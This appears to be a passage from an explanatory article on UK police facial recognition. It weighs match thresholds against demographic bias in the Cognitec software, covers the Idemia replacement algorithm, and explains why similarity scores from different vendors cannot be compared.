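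The Council could have settled the question with labelled cases. It could have taken old searches in which the police later confirmed the suspect's identity by other means, rerun them at both thresholds and counted how often the right person was on the list. It would also have needed searches for people known not to be in the database, to count how often each threshold still produced a list. According to Biometric Update, the inspectors found in 2026 that forces generally could not show that face searches had improved their performance, so the police may still not know which of the two possibilities is closer to the truth.

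### The case for a lower threshold

The Home Office and the police argue that people, not the software, decide who becomes a suspect. A trained operator compares the faces and passes any match to an investigating officer, who checks it again and looks for other evidence. The Home Office describes the results as intelligence rather than evidence, and says the police are confident that their training and procedures protect the public from the bias.

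If the checks work, a wrong candidate wastes some staff time, but the police may never identify a suspect whom the software leaves out. Suppose a correct lead is worth 50 times as much as the staff time needed to check a list. A list is then worth checking if it has more than a 2 per cent chance of containing the right person, and even at a threshold of 0.70 the chance is 57 per cent.

This calculation leaves out the harm to people whom reviewers wrongly confirm as matches. Suppose each such mistake counts as much as the work of 100 checks. If reviewers wrongly confirm someone from one in 50 wrong lists, a list needs about a 6 per cent chance of being right to be worth checking. If they do so for one in five, it needs a 30 per cent chance. The argument for a low threshold therefore depends on how often reviewers catch the software's mistakes, which the laboratory did not test.

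Reviewers have a difficult task. The software searches 19 million images for the faces most like the suspect's, so a wrong candidate will often look very much like the right one.

Some evidence favours the police. Wilding and Boffey report that, according to Council documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database by November 2025. The inspectorate, HMICFRS, also considers the searches valuable when officers use them properly, and its *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* credits them with reducing the need to publish suspects' pictures in media appeals.

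### The critics' case

The inspectors found that investigators did not always look for other evidence before acting on a match. According to Biometric Update, about a third of officers wrongly believed that a match meets the legal standard for identification evidence or were unsure whether it does. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that in a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the software and took inappropriate action. Twenty-two forces sent in incomplete audit figures for their searches or none.

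New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026) reports that police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old from Southampton, at home after Thames Valley Police's software falsely matched him to footage of a burglary. The burglary took place 100 miles away, in a city he said he had never visited. His case shows that a false match can lead to an arrest, but not how often that happens. The inspectors could not establish with certainty whether the software's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests.

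Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights, and that incorrect matches divert police resources. The campaign group Big Brother Watch objects to continued searches at settings more likely to misidentify women, Asian people and Black people. It also says that some officers treat a match as proof instead of "a probability score". That phrase also overstates what the number means, since a similarity score is not the probability of a match.

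The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), objected to learning of the bias so late. Police chiefs had known since September 2024, but the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (5 December 2025) says the regulator found out only the week before. The ICO called this disappointing because it had been in regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

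### The threshold in use

The Home Office and the Council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold the police now use. But the Home Office claims in its summary that, at the operational setting, the software returned a true match in over 99 per cent of searches where one existed. In the laboratory's results, the true positive rate was 97.4 per cent at 0.85 and 99.0 per cent at 0.80. If the Home Office took its figure from this test, the threshold is probably 0.80 or lower.

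In the test, the false positive rate was 2.7 per cent at a threshold of 0.80 and 32.6 per cent at 0.70. For Black women, it was 9.9 per cent at 0.80 and 71.6 per cent at 0.70. The laboratory has published all these rates, but an outsider who does not know the threshold in use cannot tell which ones apply. Disclosing the threshold would probably not help suspects evade a search, because they cannot easily control how closely a CCTV image resembles their custody photograph.

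### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has chosen a new algorithm from Idemia for a national face-matching service. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same photographs as the Cognitec test. At any threshold from 3,052 to 3,981, the algorithm found the right person in all 3,513 searches where that was possible, and returned nobody in the others. Its results therefore did not differ between groups.

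The groups did differ at thresholds outside that range:

| Threshold | Overall result | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|
| 2,010 | 5% false positives | 8.2% for ages 21–29 and 2.8% for ages 42–76 |
| 7,727 | 95% true positives | 97.4% for Asian people, 95.2% for white people and 92.5% for Black people. Men 96.4%, women 93.6% |

These results are much better than Cognitec's, but a perfect score on good photographs is little evidence of accuracy on poor ones. Even if all the searches had been independent, zero false positives in 3,914 would be consistent with a true rate of up to 0.08 per cent. Under the simple formula for gallery size, that rate could rise to about 8 per cent in the national database.

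The police will also have to keep the threshold within a suitable range. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test, the recommended settings will draw on the laboratory's results and other evidence, and the police can consider changing them later "as a matter of operational policy". If forces again complain about too few leads, the Council could again lower the threshold. It could decide better this time if it first measured how many correct leads and wrong lists each setting produced on real cases.

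The Home Office expected the new algorithm to come into use in 2026. According to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*, the government has since said it plans to make the algorithm available to forces "next year", so they are apparently not using it yet. The inspectorate has recommended that the Home Office establish a national face-search system by December 2027. The government also plans to require independent evidence that police facial recognition does not discriminate by age, sex or race. The requirement would be much more useful if the evidence had to cover the threshold that forces actually use.

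In the meantime, the police are searching with version 5.5 of the Cognitec software, although 5.9 is available, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec, the supplier, says that upgrades since 5.5 have improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias. The Home Office could have the laboratory test that claim with the same photographs.

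### Thresholds for live recognition in the street

Some forces also use live facial recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. Their thresholds are public. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* reports that the Metropolitan Police raised its minimum threshold from 0.60 to 0.64 in July 2024. South Wales Police also uses 0.64, and its officers must apply with a full rationale to use a lower one.

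These settings are for software from another company, NEC. A 2023 National Physical Laboratory test with a watchlist of about 178,000 images produced no false positives at thresholds of 0.64 or above and eight at thresholds from 0.60 to 0.62, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*.

POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 live alerts in 2024–25 were correct, or 99.5 per cent. It attributes this to a threshold of 0.60, but the force had moved to 0.64 by then, so most or all of the alerts probably came from the stricter setting. POST also gives a false positive rate of 0.0003 per cent, which is a share of all the faces scanned. The ten false alerts were 0.5 per cent of all alerts, which is the more relevant figure for someone an officer stops after an alert.

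Each algorithm turns a face into a set of numbers and calculates similarity in its own way, on a scale that its developer chooses, so a higher threshold on one algorithm is not necessarily stricter than a lower one on another. NEC's software had no false positives at a threshold of 0.64, while Cognitec's, at 0.70, returned someone in a third of the searches where it should have returned nobody. Idemia's thresholds run into the thousands, and Essex Police has used a threshold of 55 with software from a fourth company, Corsight.

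Putting all the scores on a scale from 0 to 1 would not make them comparable. If Cognitec squared its scores, a threshold of 0.80 would become 0.64, the same number the Metropolitan Police uses, and officers would still see the same candidates. To compare two algorithms, a force has to run both on the same photographs and gallery, find the thresholds at which they have equal false positive rates, and see which finds more of the right people.
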